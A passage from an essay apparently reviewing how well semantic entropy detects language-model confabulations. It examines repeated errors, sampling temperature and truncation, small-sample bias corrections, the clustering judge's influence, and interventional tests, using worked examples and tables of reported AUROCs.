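It is debatable whether this counts as knowledge. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, and it ranked the right answer first only after the researchers had supplied that answer. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and we would naturally call them unsure before they saw it. By that standard, high entropy on these questions would correctly indicate that the model is uncertain, but not that it lacks the fact.

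### The lower-bound defence

Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to confabulations, answers that are arbitrary as well as wrong, so it does not cover repeated errors. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* paper, Farquhar calls confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind. Farquhar and colleagues argue that because their test data also included repeated errors, the average AUROC of 0.790 is a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

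The total AUROC of 0.790 is a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations if all other errors resemble the ones the model repeats consistently. For example, if these other errors make up a quarter of the wrong answers and have an AUROC of 0.46, the AUROC for the remaining errors must be 0.90 to produce that total. But errors can also vary between samples when the model isn't missing any knowledge, because it slips in a long calculation or because the list of reference answers is incomplete. These errors raise the total AUROC. If confabulations are errors caused by missing knowledge, 0.790 is therefore a lower bound only if the repeated errors lower the total more than these errors raise it, which the AUROC alone can't show.

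If confabulations are instead defined as errors that change with the random seed, the bound holds but we learn little from it, because sampling ten answers with different seeds is nearly the same test as the definition. No repeated error, however common, could then be evidence against the method. The AUROC could still be low if right answers varied as much as wrong ones, but the cause would be false alarms rather than misses.

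A detector with a narrow purpose is perfectly respectable, and Farquhar and colleagues stated theirs openly. The trouble comes when they describe the errors it catches as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". This is a claim about causes, and it could be false. To test it, researchers would need a way to identify confabulations that doesn't depend on varying the seed. Two are available:

- **Questions the model can't have learned to answer.** Researchers could invent a person and ask where that person was born. No text contains the answer, so any town the model names is made up. If it names the same town in every sample, semantic entropy has missed a confabulation.
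- **Irrelevant details other than the seed.** The seed is only one example in the definition that Farquhar and colleagues give. An answer that stays the same across seeds but changes after a friendly preamble is also arbitrary. By this standard, the real errors that Simhi and colleagues produced with the child's preamble are confabulations, and semantic entropy misses some of them.

If the claim is true, semantic entropy should be high for most of the errors identified in this way, and errors with other causes should have no higher entropy than right answers. Many made-up answers with zero entropy would count against the first prediction, and highly varied answers from models that have the relevant knowledge would count against the second.

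The claim that zero entropy correctly reflected a confident model also needs evidence beyond the samples' agreement. Without it, the claim could be made about every repeated error and never be shown wrong. TruthfulQA provides such evidence, because Qwen2 7B also endorsed the misconceptions when asked directly. On the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, P(True) instead suggests a lack of confidence.

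### Energy scores and second opinions

Researchers have proposed two main remedies for repeated errors, one of which uses more information from the same model. *Semantic Energy* tested Qwen3 8B and ERNIE 21B on English trivia and Chinese factual questions. When all the samples for a question fell into one cluster, the answer was wrong between 14 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

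To tell the wrong ones apart, the paper goes back to the logits. The softmax function, which turns them into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. *Semantic Energy* proposes that the lost information, the size of the logits, indicates how well training prepared the model for the question. For a cluster $C$ from $n$ samples, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its $t$-th token, the score is

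$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

Large logits give a low score, which the paper treats as low uncertainty. On the single-cluster questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Over all questions, the score's gain over semantic entropy was 0.03 to 0.06.

Beating a constant is easy, and a score doesn't need logits to do it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary token probabilities reached up to 0.63 on self-consistent errors. *Semantic Energy* also notes that training doesn't fix the scale of the logits, so they behave only roughly like energies. The gains suggest that a model's outputs contain some information about its repeated errors that semantic entropy doesn't use, but the amount seems modest.

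The other remedy is to ask other models too. Hamidieh and colleagues measure how similar a model's answers are to one another, then subtract how similar they are to other models' answers. The difference is large when the model's answers agree with one another but not with those of the other models. They add this difference to a measure of the model's own inconsistency, which is closely related to semantic entropy. For a fair comparison, they kept the number of samples at ten, drawing two from each of five models instead of ten from one.

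The combined score had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by 0.13 to 0.15 on the three that benefited most. Even in the 5 per cent of cases where a model's own answers agreed most, its wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than its right answers did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AUROC on factual questions rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

Comparing answers across models works because different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The comparison should work less well for misconceptions that many models have learned from similar text, and the gain on TruthfulQA was small. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this result to questions with several valid answers, but they also warn that models with similar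 training data may disagree too little.

The gains are larger than those from logits, but they say less about the first model's uncertainty, since the other models may simply have learned the fact. Tan and colleagues built a detector that makes this visible. It combines a classifier on the answering model's hidden states with one on the hidden states of a second model that reads the answer:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{other}}$$

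They chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on separate validation data. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the science answers of Qwen2.5 7B, the best weight was 1, which excludes the smaller model's hidden states. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.83 to 0.87. This improvement came entirely from the larger model's processing of the answer, so it isn't evidence that the smaller model had uncertainty that semantic entropy failed to measure.

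## Sampling settings

Two people can put the same question to the same model and get different semantic entropies because one of them sampled at a higher temperature. This is consistent with the variation reading, which treats semantic entropy only as a prediction of how much new samples will differ at the same settings. It is harder to reconcile with the ignorance and doubt readings, because changing the temperature doesn't change what the model has learned.

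Ou and colleagues list four possible sources of variation in a model's output: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities, and the decoding process that turns those probabilities into text. They class semantic entropy as a measure of variation from the last two. Whoever runs the test chooses the decoding process.

### How temperature changes the score

If the two tokens in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, are different answers, the entropy is 0.22 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.50 at temperature 1 and 0.64 at temperature 2. It approaches zero as the temperature falls towards zero, and approaches 0.69, the value for a coin flip, as the temperature rises.

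A model may be equally accurate at different sampling temperatures. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found no statistically significant change in accuracy on multiple-choice problems between temperatures 0 and 1. But at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), semantic entropy is zero on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while all the scores change. If every question had just two possible answers, temperature would never affect the order of the exact entropies. For example, an 80–20 split would always score below a 60–40 split. With more than two answers, distributions can differ in shape, and temperature can change their order. Suppose every answer is a single token, question A has five equally likely answers, and question B has one answer with a probability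 of 60 per cent and forty others with 1 per cent each.

| Setting | Entropy of A | Entropy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.61 | 2.15 |
| Temperature 2 | 1.61 | 3.53 |
| Temperature 1, keeping only the top 90 per cent of the probability | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Temperature 1, average discrete score from ten samples | 1.38 | 1.18 |

At temperature 1, B has the higher entropy because its forty rare answers together have 40 per cent of the probability. At temperature 0.5, those answers have almost no probability, and B's entropy falls far below A's. If the model's most probable answer is right on questions like B and wrong on questions like A, halving the temperature raises the AUROC of the exact entropies from 0 to 1.

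### Experiments with different temperatures

Farquhar and colleagues say they did not find their method "particularly sensitive to details of the sampling scheme". They presumably mean how well it detects errors, since the scores themselves must change. This may well be true for small changes to the settings they used, but later experiments found larger effects over a wider range.

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each question at temperatures between 0.1 and 1. They graded a separate answer drawn at 0.1, as in the *Nature* study. The best temperature for semantic entropy depended on both the model and the dataset. It was about 0.6 on trivia and 0.3 on school arithmetic for Falcon 40B, and 1.0 on trivia for the smaller Falcon 7B.

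Their remedy is to use several temperatures for each question. In their experiments, the five answers came from temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, one from each. Averaged over three models and four datasets, the AUROCs for semantic entropy were:

| How they chose the temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The best one for each model and dataset | 0.764 |
| A different temperature for each of the five answers | 0.740 |
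| The one that did best on other models and datasets | 0.724 |
| One at random | 0.711 |

The scores in the top row are inflated because the best temperature was picked using the test questions themselves. The random choices also include a temperature of 0.1, at which answers seldom vary. Even so, the differences can be large. For Falcon 40B on arithmetic, the best temperature gave 0.768, while the one that had done best elsewhere gave 0.654. That gap is about as large as semantic entropy's advantage over naive entropy in the 2024 experiments.

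Mixing temperatures makes semantic entropy more reliable as an error detector but harder to interpret. The five answers no longer come from a single distribution, so the score doesn't estimate the entropy of any distribution the model would use to answer.

Low temperatures cause trouble partly because the samples all agree more often, which leaves more questions tied at zero entropy. Ten samples from the 80–20 split all agree about 11 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 55 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) reports that lowering the temperature to 0.5 made uncertainty harder to estimate from samples, and its authors didn't expect such methods to work at all at very low temperatures. In the main experiments, they sampled most models at temperature 1 but LLaMA 2 at its default of 0.6, so a lower score for LLaMA 2 could come from the temperature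 alone.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted the temperature instead of fixing it in advance. For each model and dataset, they used about 60,000 questions with known answers to find the temperature at which the model's token probabilities best matched the right answers. These are the AUROCs of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen 2.5 7B, with a greedy answer graded:

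| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Google searches | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| Questions with a source passage | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

In this study, a temperature of 0.5 does better than 1, contrary to *Generating with Confidence*, but the study's other figures make me doubt that the temperatures are labelled correctly. Qwen answered only a third of the Google searches correctly, and at temperature 1 the average gap between its confidence (the share of samples in the largest cluster) and its accuracy was 0.487. With accuracy that low, so wide a gap must come mostly from overconfidence. Lowering the temperature makes samples agree more, which should widen the gap, yet it fell to 0.319 at the setting labelled 0.5. The results would make sense if that setting had flattened the probabilities. Either way,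 rescaling the logits changed the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 without changing what the model had learned.

A fitted temperature depends on labelled examples, as do the thresholds that Raveendran and colleagues tuned. When the temperature is fitted, good results across subjects are therefore weaker evidence that semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

### Removing rare answers

Farquhar and colleagues use both nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, and top-K sampling, which keeps only the 50 most probable tokens.

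Nucleus sampling can turn a small difference in entropy between two questions into a large one. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, the first alone exceeds the 90 per cent threshold, so the second can never be sampled and the entropy is zero instead of 0.28. If the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, both answers can be sampled and the entropy is 0.35.

The effect of the cut-off also depends on the temperature. Programs usually apply the temperature first, so at a temperature of 0.5 the 80–20 split becomes 94–6 and the cut-off removes the less likely answer. Zero entropy may then mean only that the alternatives had less than a tenth of the probability after temperature scaling.

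Top-K sampling matters less for short answers. If a hundred answers are equally likely, keeping only 50 of them lowers the exact entropy from 4.61 to 3.91, but the discrete score from ten samples can't exceed 2.30 in either case.

A model gives a little probability to many continuations that make no sense, and truncation reduces noise by removing them. But it may also remove rare answers that are real alternatives, and the remaining samples can't show whether it did. Cecere and colleagues left the effects of truncation to later work.

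### Too few samples

Ten samples from the 80–20 split give a discrete score of zero when they all agree, although the true entropy is 0.50. Other sets of ten give scores above 0.50, but the errors don't cancel out, and the average is 0.44. Entropy computed from counted shares is too low on average. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) traces this finding back to work by Miller in 1955. With $K$ possible meanings and $N$ samples, the standard approximation is

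$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] \approx H - \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

For two meanings and ten samples, the approximation gives a shortfall of 0.05, close to the actual 0.06. It becomes inaccurate when there are more meanings than samples, which is also when the shortfall tends to be largest. Too few samples can also change the order of questions. In the table above, question B has the higher true entropy at temperature 1, but ten samples give it a lower average score than A because they miss most of its rare answers.

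McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the shortfall in five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They compared discrete entropy from ten samples with an estimate from 100 samples that also used token probabilities, and found that the ten-sample score was usually too low. To correct it, they borrowed methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once in $n$ samples, the estimated share of the probability that belongs to meanings already seen is

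$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

A correction by Chao and Shen uses this to adjust the entropy, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of samples in cluster $i$:

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each share by $\hat C$ leaves room for meanings that haven't appeared yet. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that share appears at all, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. In a typical set of ten samples from question B, the main answer appears six times and four other answers appear once each. The set's discrete entropy is 1.23, and the correction raises this to 1.84, closer to the true 2.15.

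McCabe and colleagues improved on this by estimating the number of meanings partly from how similar the answers are. On life-science questions, their version cut the average squared error for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.68 to 0.80. It also predicted wrong answers better than the other entropy estimates. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines similar techniques and finds that the gains are largest with the fewest samples.

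But a simple estimate of the number of possible meanings, which doesn't use their probabilities, predicted errors even better. Evidently, a score can predict errors well without accurately estimating entropy. McCabe and colleagues suggest that all these scores may be better understood as "indicators of semantic diversity", which is close to the variation reading.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. They start with a belief about the probabilities of the meanings and update it with each sample. If $c_j$ of $N$ samples have meaning $j$, the expected probability of that meaning is

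$$\frac{c_j+\alpha}{N+K\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ pulls the estimate towards an even spread. They then average the entropy over all the distributions that the updated belief allows. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, ten samples that all agree give 0.25 nats instead of zero.

The full method also uses token probabilities. If the model wrote "Canberra" with a probability of 0.7, the Canberra cluster has a probability of at least 0.7, so even one sample is informative. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so the method uses a prior estimated from a small separate set of questions. It keeps sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the original method with 59 per cent as many samples. Their method reduces the researcher's uncertainty about the entropy, which is separate from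 any uncertainty the model has about the answer.

Random sampling also makes scores change from one run to the next. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, replace it with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and ends with a list of different answers and their probabilities. They point out that 30 to 50 per cent of random samples are duplicates when answers are short. Discrete semantic entropy counts these duplicates to estimate probabilities, but reading the probabilities directly is more precise. Beam search removes the random variation but introduces a small bias, because it ignores every answer not on the list.

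A handful of samples may be enough to rank questions. Lamb and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 for Llama 3.1 8B on Google searches, and the AUROC hardly changed. Confidence did match accuracy more closely with more samples, but there was little further gain after about ten.

### A score that doesn't depend on the settings

Taking more samples brings the estimate closer to the entropy at the chosen temperature, but doesn't show which temperature is right. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) assumes that low temperatures underestimate uncertainty and high ones add noise unrelated to it. The study compared a model's accuracy when entropy fell steadily during reasoning with its accuracy when entropy didn't. The difference was 23 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. With 300 problems, each figure is uncertain by about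 6 points, so these results don't favour any one temperature.

Keeling and Street suggest that researchers could adopt a convention of always sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, the usual setting in training. But later training can change how concentrated the probabilities are, and some models trained on human preferences give nearly the same answer every time at any ordinary temperature. The convention would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that they measure uncertainty. At temperature 1, question B has more entropy than A, yet the model has a clear favourite on B and none on A, so one could reasonably call it less certain about A.

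Another option is to choose the temperature at which confidence matches accuracy, which is roughly what Lamb and colleagues did. This ties the score to the error rate, which is outside the sampling procedure. But a good match with accuracy would then result from the fitting, so it would not be evidence that the score measures doubt. The fitted temperature also depends on both the dataset and the model, so the same model could get two different scores for the same question, depending on which dataset the question came from.

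Agreement across settings would be better evidence. One could rank the same questions by semantic entropy at several temperatures, with and without truncation, and keep only the pairs of questions whose order never changes. If semantic entropy predicted errors about as well on those pairs as on all pairs, its success wouldn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. If most pairs changed order, it would make little sense to call the model more uncertain about one question than another without naming the settings.

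## Deciding which answers mean the same

Semantic entropy depends on both the model that answers the question and the clustering judge, which is the model that groups the answers. A different judge can change the score even when the sampled answers stay the same.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example. They asked LLaMA 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one says 1998 and two say 1 October 1998. If the judge keeps the year and the date apart, the discrete entropy is

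$$-\left(\tfrac13 \log \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \log \tfrac23\right) \approx 0.37 + 0.27 = 0.64$$

If the judge merges the answers giving the full date with those giving only the year, the entropy is zero. The judge kept them apart, so the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues call this clustering overly sensitive, but the judge applied their rule correctly. The rule requires entailment in both directions, and the full date entails the year but not the reverse.

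### How much detail counts

Whether the day matters depends on why someone is asking. A viewer may only want the year, but a lawyer checking when a contract began may need the day. If three answers named three different days in 1998, the entropy would be 1.10 nats if they were grouped by day and zero if they were grouped by year. Both figures could be right, because a model can be sure of the year and unsure of the day.

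The BSkyB answers, by contrast, differ only in detail, because "1998" is consistent with the answer that gives the day. The 0.64 nats therefore measure variation in how specific the model's answers were, which isn't disagreement whether the reader wants the year or the day.

The question often indicates how much detail matters, which is one reason to show it to the judge. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* trained a judge with and without the question. A score based on the judge had an average AUROC of 0.759 with the question and 0.742 without it. The difference may be smaller when models answer in complete sentences, because these repeat much of the question.

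### When the order of the answers matters

A looser rule would merge any two answers that don't contradict each other. This fixes the BSkyB example but causes trouble if another sample says 3 March 1998. The year is compatible with both dates, but the dates contradict each other. Because the greedy algorithm checks only the first member of each cluster, the result depends on which answer comes first:

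| Order of the answers | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, 1 October 1998, 3 March 1998 | All three together | 0 |
| 1 October 1998, 1998, 3 March 1998 | The first two together, the third alone | 0.64 |
| 1 October 1998, 3 March 1998, 1998 | The first and third together, the second alone | 0.64 |

In the first row, the algorithm compares each date with "1998" but never with the other dates. Requiring entailment in both directions avoids this only if the judge makes no mistakes.

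*Functional Entropy* (2026) tested how much the order of sampled programs matters when the judge decides whether two programs do the same thing. For each of 100 problems, it shuffled ten sampled programs ten times, with two models and two programming languages. The AUROCs changed little. Scores from different shuffles correlated above 0.82 in all 12 settings and above 0.94 in ten. Some of the remaining variation may come from the judge, whose verdict on the same pair can change between runs.

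*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) removes the arbitrary order by starting with the most probable answers and comparing each later one with the most probable member of every cluster. Its criterion is whether two answers "give the same answer to the question", which fits the BSkyB case better than entailment does. But it still treats two answers as matching each other if both match a cluster's most probable member.

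### Three kinds of judge

Most studies group answers by meaning using an entailment model (such as DeBERTa), a prompted general language model or an embedding model. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program then groups two answers together if the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 when they point in the same direction) exceeds a threshold.

McCabe and colleagues compared all three with a person, who sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning. The questions all had several right answers. On those where the person found more than one meaning, the judges agreed with the person on the following shares of answer pairs:

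| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, without the question | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini, with the question | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, depending on the threshold | 0.66 to 0.82 |

Even with agreement of 0.85, a judge would disagree with the person on about seven of the 45 pairs in a set of ten answers. Agreement may be higher on questions with one right answer, which usually produce fewer meanings to tell apart.

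The judges also tend to make different mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tested an entailment model on pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The average entailment probability was only 0.29, because the short answer doesn't entail the extra details. By contrast, an embedding model rated answers as similar even when the study changed the key fact, for example by replacing Darwin with Alfred Wallace. The average similarity to the original was 0.91. The study deliberately used difficult pairs, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in practice.

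Entailment models therefore tend to split answers that agree, and embeddings tend to merge answers that conflict. If all ten answers mean the same thing and the judge wrongly puts one in its own cluster, the entropy rises from zero to 0.33. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that wrongly splitting answers inflates entropy particularly for short trivia answers. McCabe and colleagues point out that this error can partly offset the underestimate caused by sampling too few answers, so a score can look accurate despite both errors.

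An embedding threshold also has to suit the text being compared. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.75, chosen with help from native speakers, for answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Comparing semantic entropy across these languages assumes that a similarity of 0.75 reflects the same closeness in meaning in Bengali as in English.

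### Changing the judge but not the answers

The most direct test of the judge's influence keeps the samples and correctness labels fixed and changes only the grouping. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* did this for six models, three of which answered questions about images. It replaced a DeBERTa entailment model with an embedding model that it had trained to recognise answers stating the same fact. The table gives average AUROCs for semantic entropy and for Kernel Language Entropy, which uses degrees of similarity:

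| Questions | Semantic entropy, entailment judge | Semantic entropy, trained judge | Kernel Language Entropy, entailment judge | Kernel Language Entropy, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.855 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.555 | 0.739 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| Three sets about images | 0.641 | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.726 |
| All | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.677 | 0.756 |

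For Phi-3.5 mini on trivia, replacing the entailment judge with a trained one raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.458, which is below chance, to 0.843, even though the model's answers and knowledge were the same. The choice of judge also changed how semantic entropy ranked against mean token entropy, which needs only a single answer. Mean token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.640, higher than semantic entropy with the entailment judge but lower than semantic entropy with the trained one.

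The entailment judge probably did so badly because the study didn't limit the length or form of the answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) reports 0.838 for semantic entropy with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia, compared with 0.602 in this study.

*Anchor and Check* (2026) found that the choice of judge mattered much less with short answers. Its main judge merged answers only if their words matched exactly after standardisation. Replacing this judge with a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement by 0.011 to 0.026 on trivia and Google searches. The differences between methods changed by no more than 0.004. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter most when models can phrase their answers freely.

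The gains from the trained judge may not reflect better measurement of agreement, because its training data used correctness labels. It learned to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart, but it never saw two matching wrong answers labelled as agreeing. A judge that groups right answers and scatters wrong ones would raise the AUROC without measuring agreement any better. As evidence against this concern, the study reports that its judge gives two ways of saying "Paris" a similarity of 0.975 and two ways of saying "Madrid" 0.980. This is encouraging, but it is one example about a very well-known fact.

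With the trained judge, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the strictest setting tested, increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751. The study kept a threshold of 0.5 to avoid tuning on its test data. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as their judge partly because it detected confabulations well and partly because it agreed with people. Only its agreement with people bears on whether its clusters are correct.

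### Degrees of similarity

Soft methods let answers agree partly. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) uses the ordinary entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues, and Li and Du use a more general formula, the Rényi entropy:

$$U_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i \lambda_i^{\alpha}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary entropy. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the dominant meanings.

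Suppose a judge gives "1998" and "1 October 1998" a similarity of 0.8. The simplest matrix for the three BSkyB answers has a 1 for each identical pair and 0.8 for the others. Its scaled eigenvalues are 0.91, 0.09 and 0, so the ordinary entropy is 0.30. That is between the 0.64 for putting the two dates in separate clusters and the 0 for putting them in the same one. With $\alpha = 2$, the entropy is 0.17.

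Li and Du's full method multiplies embedding similarity by entailment similarity, after taking the square root of each, so a pair must do reasonably well on both to count as similar. It then lets each answer belong partly to several clusters and computes $U_2$ from a matrix built from those clusters. The average AUROCs on four sets of questions, with ten samples each, were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Li and Du |
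|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.828 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

Forcing each answer into a single cluster lowered the method's result for Llama 3.2 1B from 0.809 to 0.794, which suggests that partial membership helps. But the choice of $\alpha$ matters about as much, since the result with $\alpha$ close to 1 was 0.796, slightly worse than plain semantic entropy. Li and Du chose $\alpha = 2$ after trying six values on the same four datasets, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

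In the judge-swapping study, Kernel Language Entropy beat semantic entropy by 0.067 with the entailment judge but by only 0.030 with the trained one. Using degrees of similarity seems to help most when the judge is poor, because a missed match no longer counts as complete disagreement. But it can't correct a badly wrong similarity score. If half of a model's answers name Darwin and half name Wallace, and the judge gives the two a similarity of 0.91, the entropy of the matrix is 0.18 instead of 0.69.

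### Could the judge produce the link with errors?

A judge's mistakes could make semantic entropy predict errors even if the model's answers to each question never varied in meaning. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, in different words, to each of 100 familiar questions and 100 technical ones. It gets 10 of the familiar questions and 50 of the technical ones wrong. The judge misses 2 per cent of matches on familiar topics and 20 per cent on technical ones. The entropy is zero only if the judge matches all nine later answers to the first, which happens on 83 per cent of the familiar questions and 13 per cent of the technical ones. A score that records only whether the entropy is above zero then has an AUROC of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance, and the judge's mistakes account for the whole difference.

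Correcting for such mistakes is harder than it sounds. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, study a judge that declares two answers with different meanings equivalent with probability $q$, and two answers that share meaning $c$ equivalent with probability

$$q + \Delta w_c$$

where $w_c$ is the judge's sensitivity to that meaning. They prove that for nearly all sets of unequal sensitivities, the entropy is harder to estimate than with equal ones, even if every $w_c$ is known and the judge recognises each meaning at least as well as before. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which meaning an answer has, so nobody knows which $w_c$ to correct for. The proof concerns very weak judges and large numbers of samples, so it doesn't say how large the error is with ten samples and a good judge.

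In practice the sensitivities are unknown, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one model always means the same thing, but its judge randomly misses half of all matches. Another model is split evenly between two meanings and has a perfect judge. In both cases, each later answer has an even chance of being judged to match the first, so these comparisons can't show whether the judge is weak or the model is divided. The greedy algorithm may even give the higher entropy to the model that always means the same thing. With the weak judge, about half the answers join the first cluster and about half of the rest join the second, so ten answers might split 6, 3 and 1, with an entropy of 0.90. The evenly divided model gets at most 0.69.

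Comparing every pair of answers can distinguish the weak judge from a perfect one. If A matches B and B matches C, a perfect judge always matches A with C, but the weak judge fails to do so half the time. The greedy shortcut skips many of the comparisons that would reveal these failures.

The judge-swapping results give some reason to think that judges' mistakes hide more of the link between semantic entropy and wrong answers than they create. If an entailment model's mistakes were the main source of the link, a better judge should lower the AUROC, but the trained judge raised it. Exact matching, which uses no subject knowledge, also predicted errors slightly better than an entailment model in *Anchor and Check*. Neither result is conclusive, because the trained judge learned from correctness labels, and exact matching may still separate matching answers more often when they contain unfamiliar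 names, which have more variant spellings.

A more direct test would give the judge ten paraphrases of one fixed answer to each question. Any entropy among them would come from the judge alone. If that entropy predicted which questions the model gets wrong, part of semantic entropy's AUROC would not come from the model's uncertainty. No published study appears to have tried this, although it needs only paraphrases that people have checked.

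## Tests that change what the model knows or how it was trained

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing different questions. Questions with high entropy also tend to be harder, to have longer answers or to allow several right ones, so a correlation between entropy and errors could have many causes. In an interventional test, researchers ask the model the same question twice and change one thing in between, such as what the model knows. If the entropy changes, the question can't have caused the change.

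If semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty, then giving the model a fact it lacks should lower its semantic entropy on questions about that fact, and training that makes its answers more or less varied without changing what it knows should leave its semantic entropy unchanged.

Semantic entropy can't fully pass a test of the variety prediction, because it measures variety. If training can change how varied a model's answers are without changing what the model knows, the entropies of two differently trained models aren't comparable as amounts of missing knowledge. The ranking of questions within one model could still be sound, as long as the training raises or lowers their entropies without reordering them.

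### Adding the missing fact to the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a fact is to put it in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the TriviaQA passages that researchers usually withhold. Accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, out of a possible 2.30. They ran this test to check their classifier, which estimates semantic entropy from the model's hidden states. The classifier's estimates also fell, although its training data included no passages.

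The questions were the same with and without the passages, so their subject, wording and number of right answers can't explain the drop. This supports the ignorance reading. But a passage makes a question easier for any model, so the result doesn't show that entropy tracks what Llama in particular had learned. Llama may also have copied a name from the passage, which would make its answers agree whether or not the passage was true. Adding false or irrelevant text would help to separate these possibilities:

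| Text added to the prompt | Entropy if the model weighs the text against what it knows | Entropy if the model copies |
|---|---|---|
| True passage, fact unknown to the model | Falls | Falls |
| False passage, fact unknown to the model | Falls | Falls |
| False passage, fact known to the model | Rises | Stays low, with a new answer |
| Irrelevant passage | Stays about the same | Falls if the model picks a name from it |

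Giving the model a false passage about a fact it lacks also separates ignorance from doubt. If the model accepts the passage, it still lacks the fact but no longer has any doubt. A fall in entropy would then be consistent with entropy measuring doubt, and would be evidence against it measuring ignorance. Kossen and colleagues report none of these controls.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, studied a wider range of cases. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. They propose five rules for how an uncertainty score should respond:

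- If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, the score should fall.
- If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, the score should rise.
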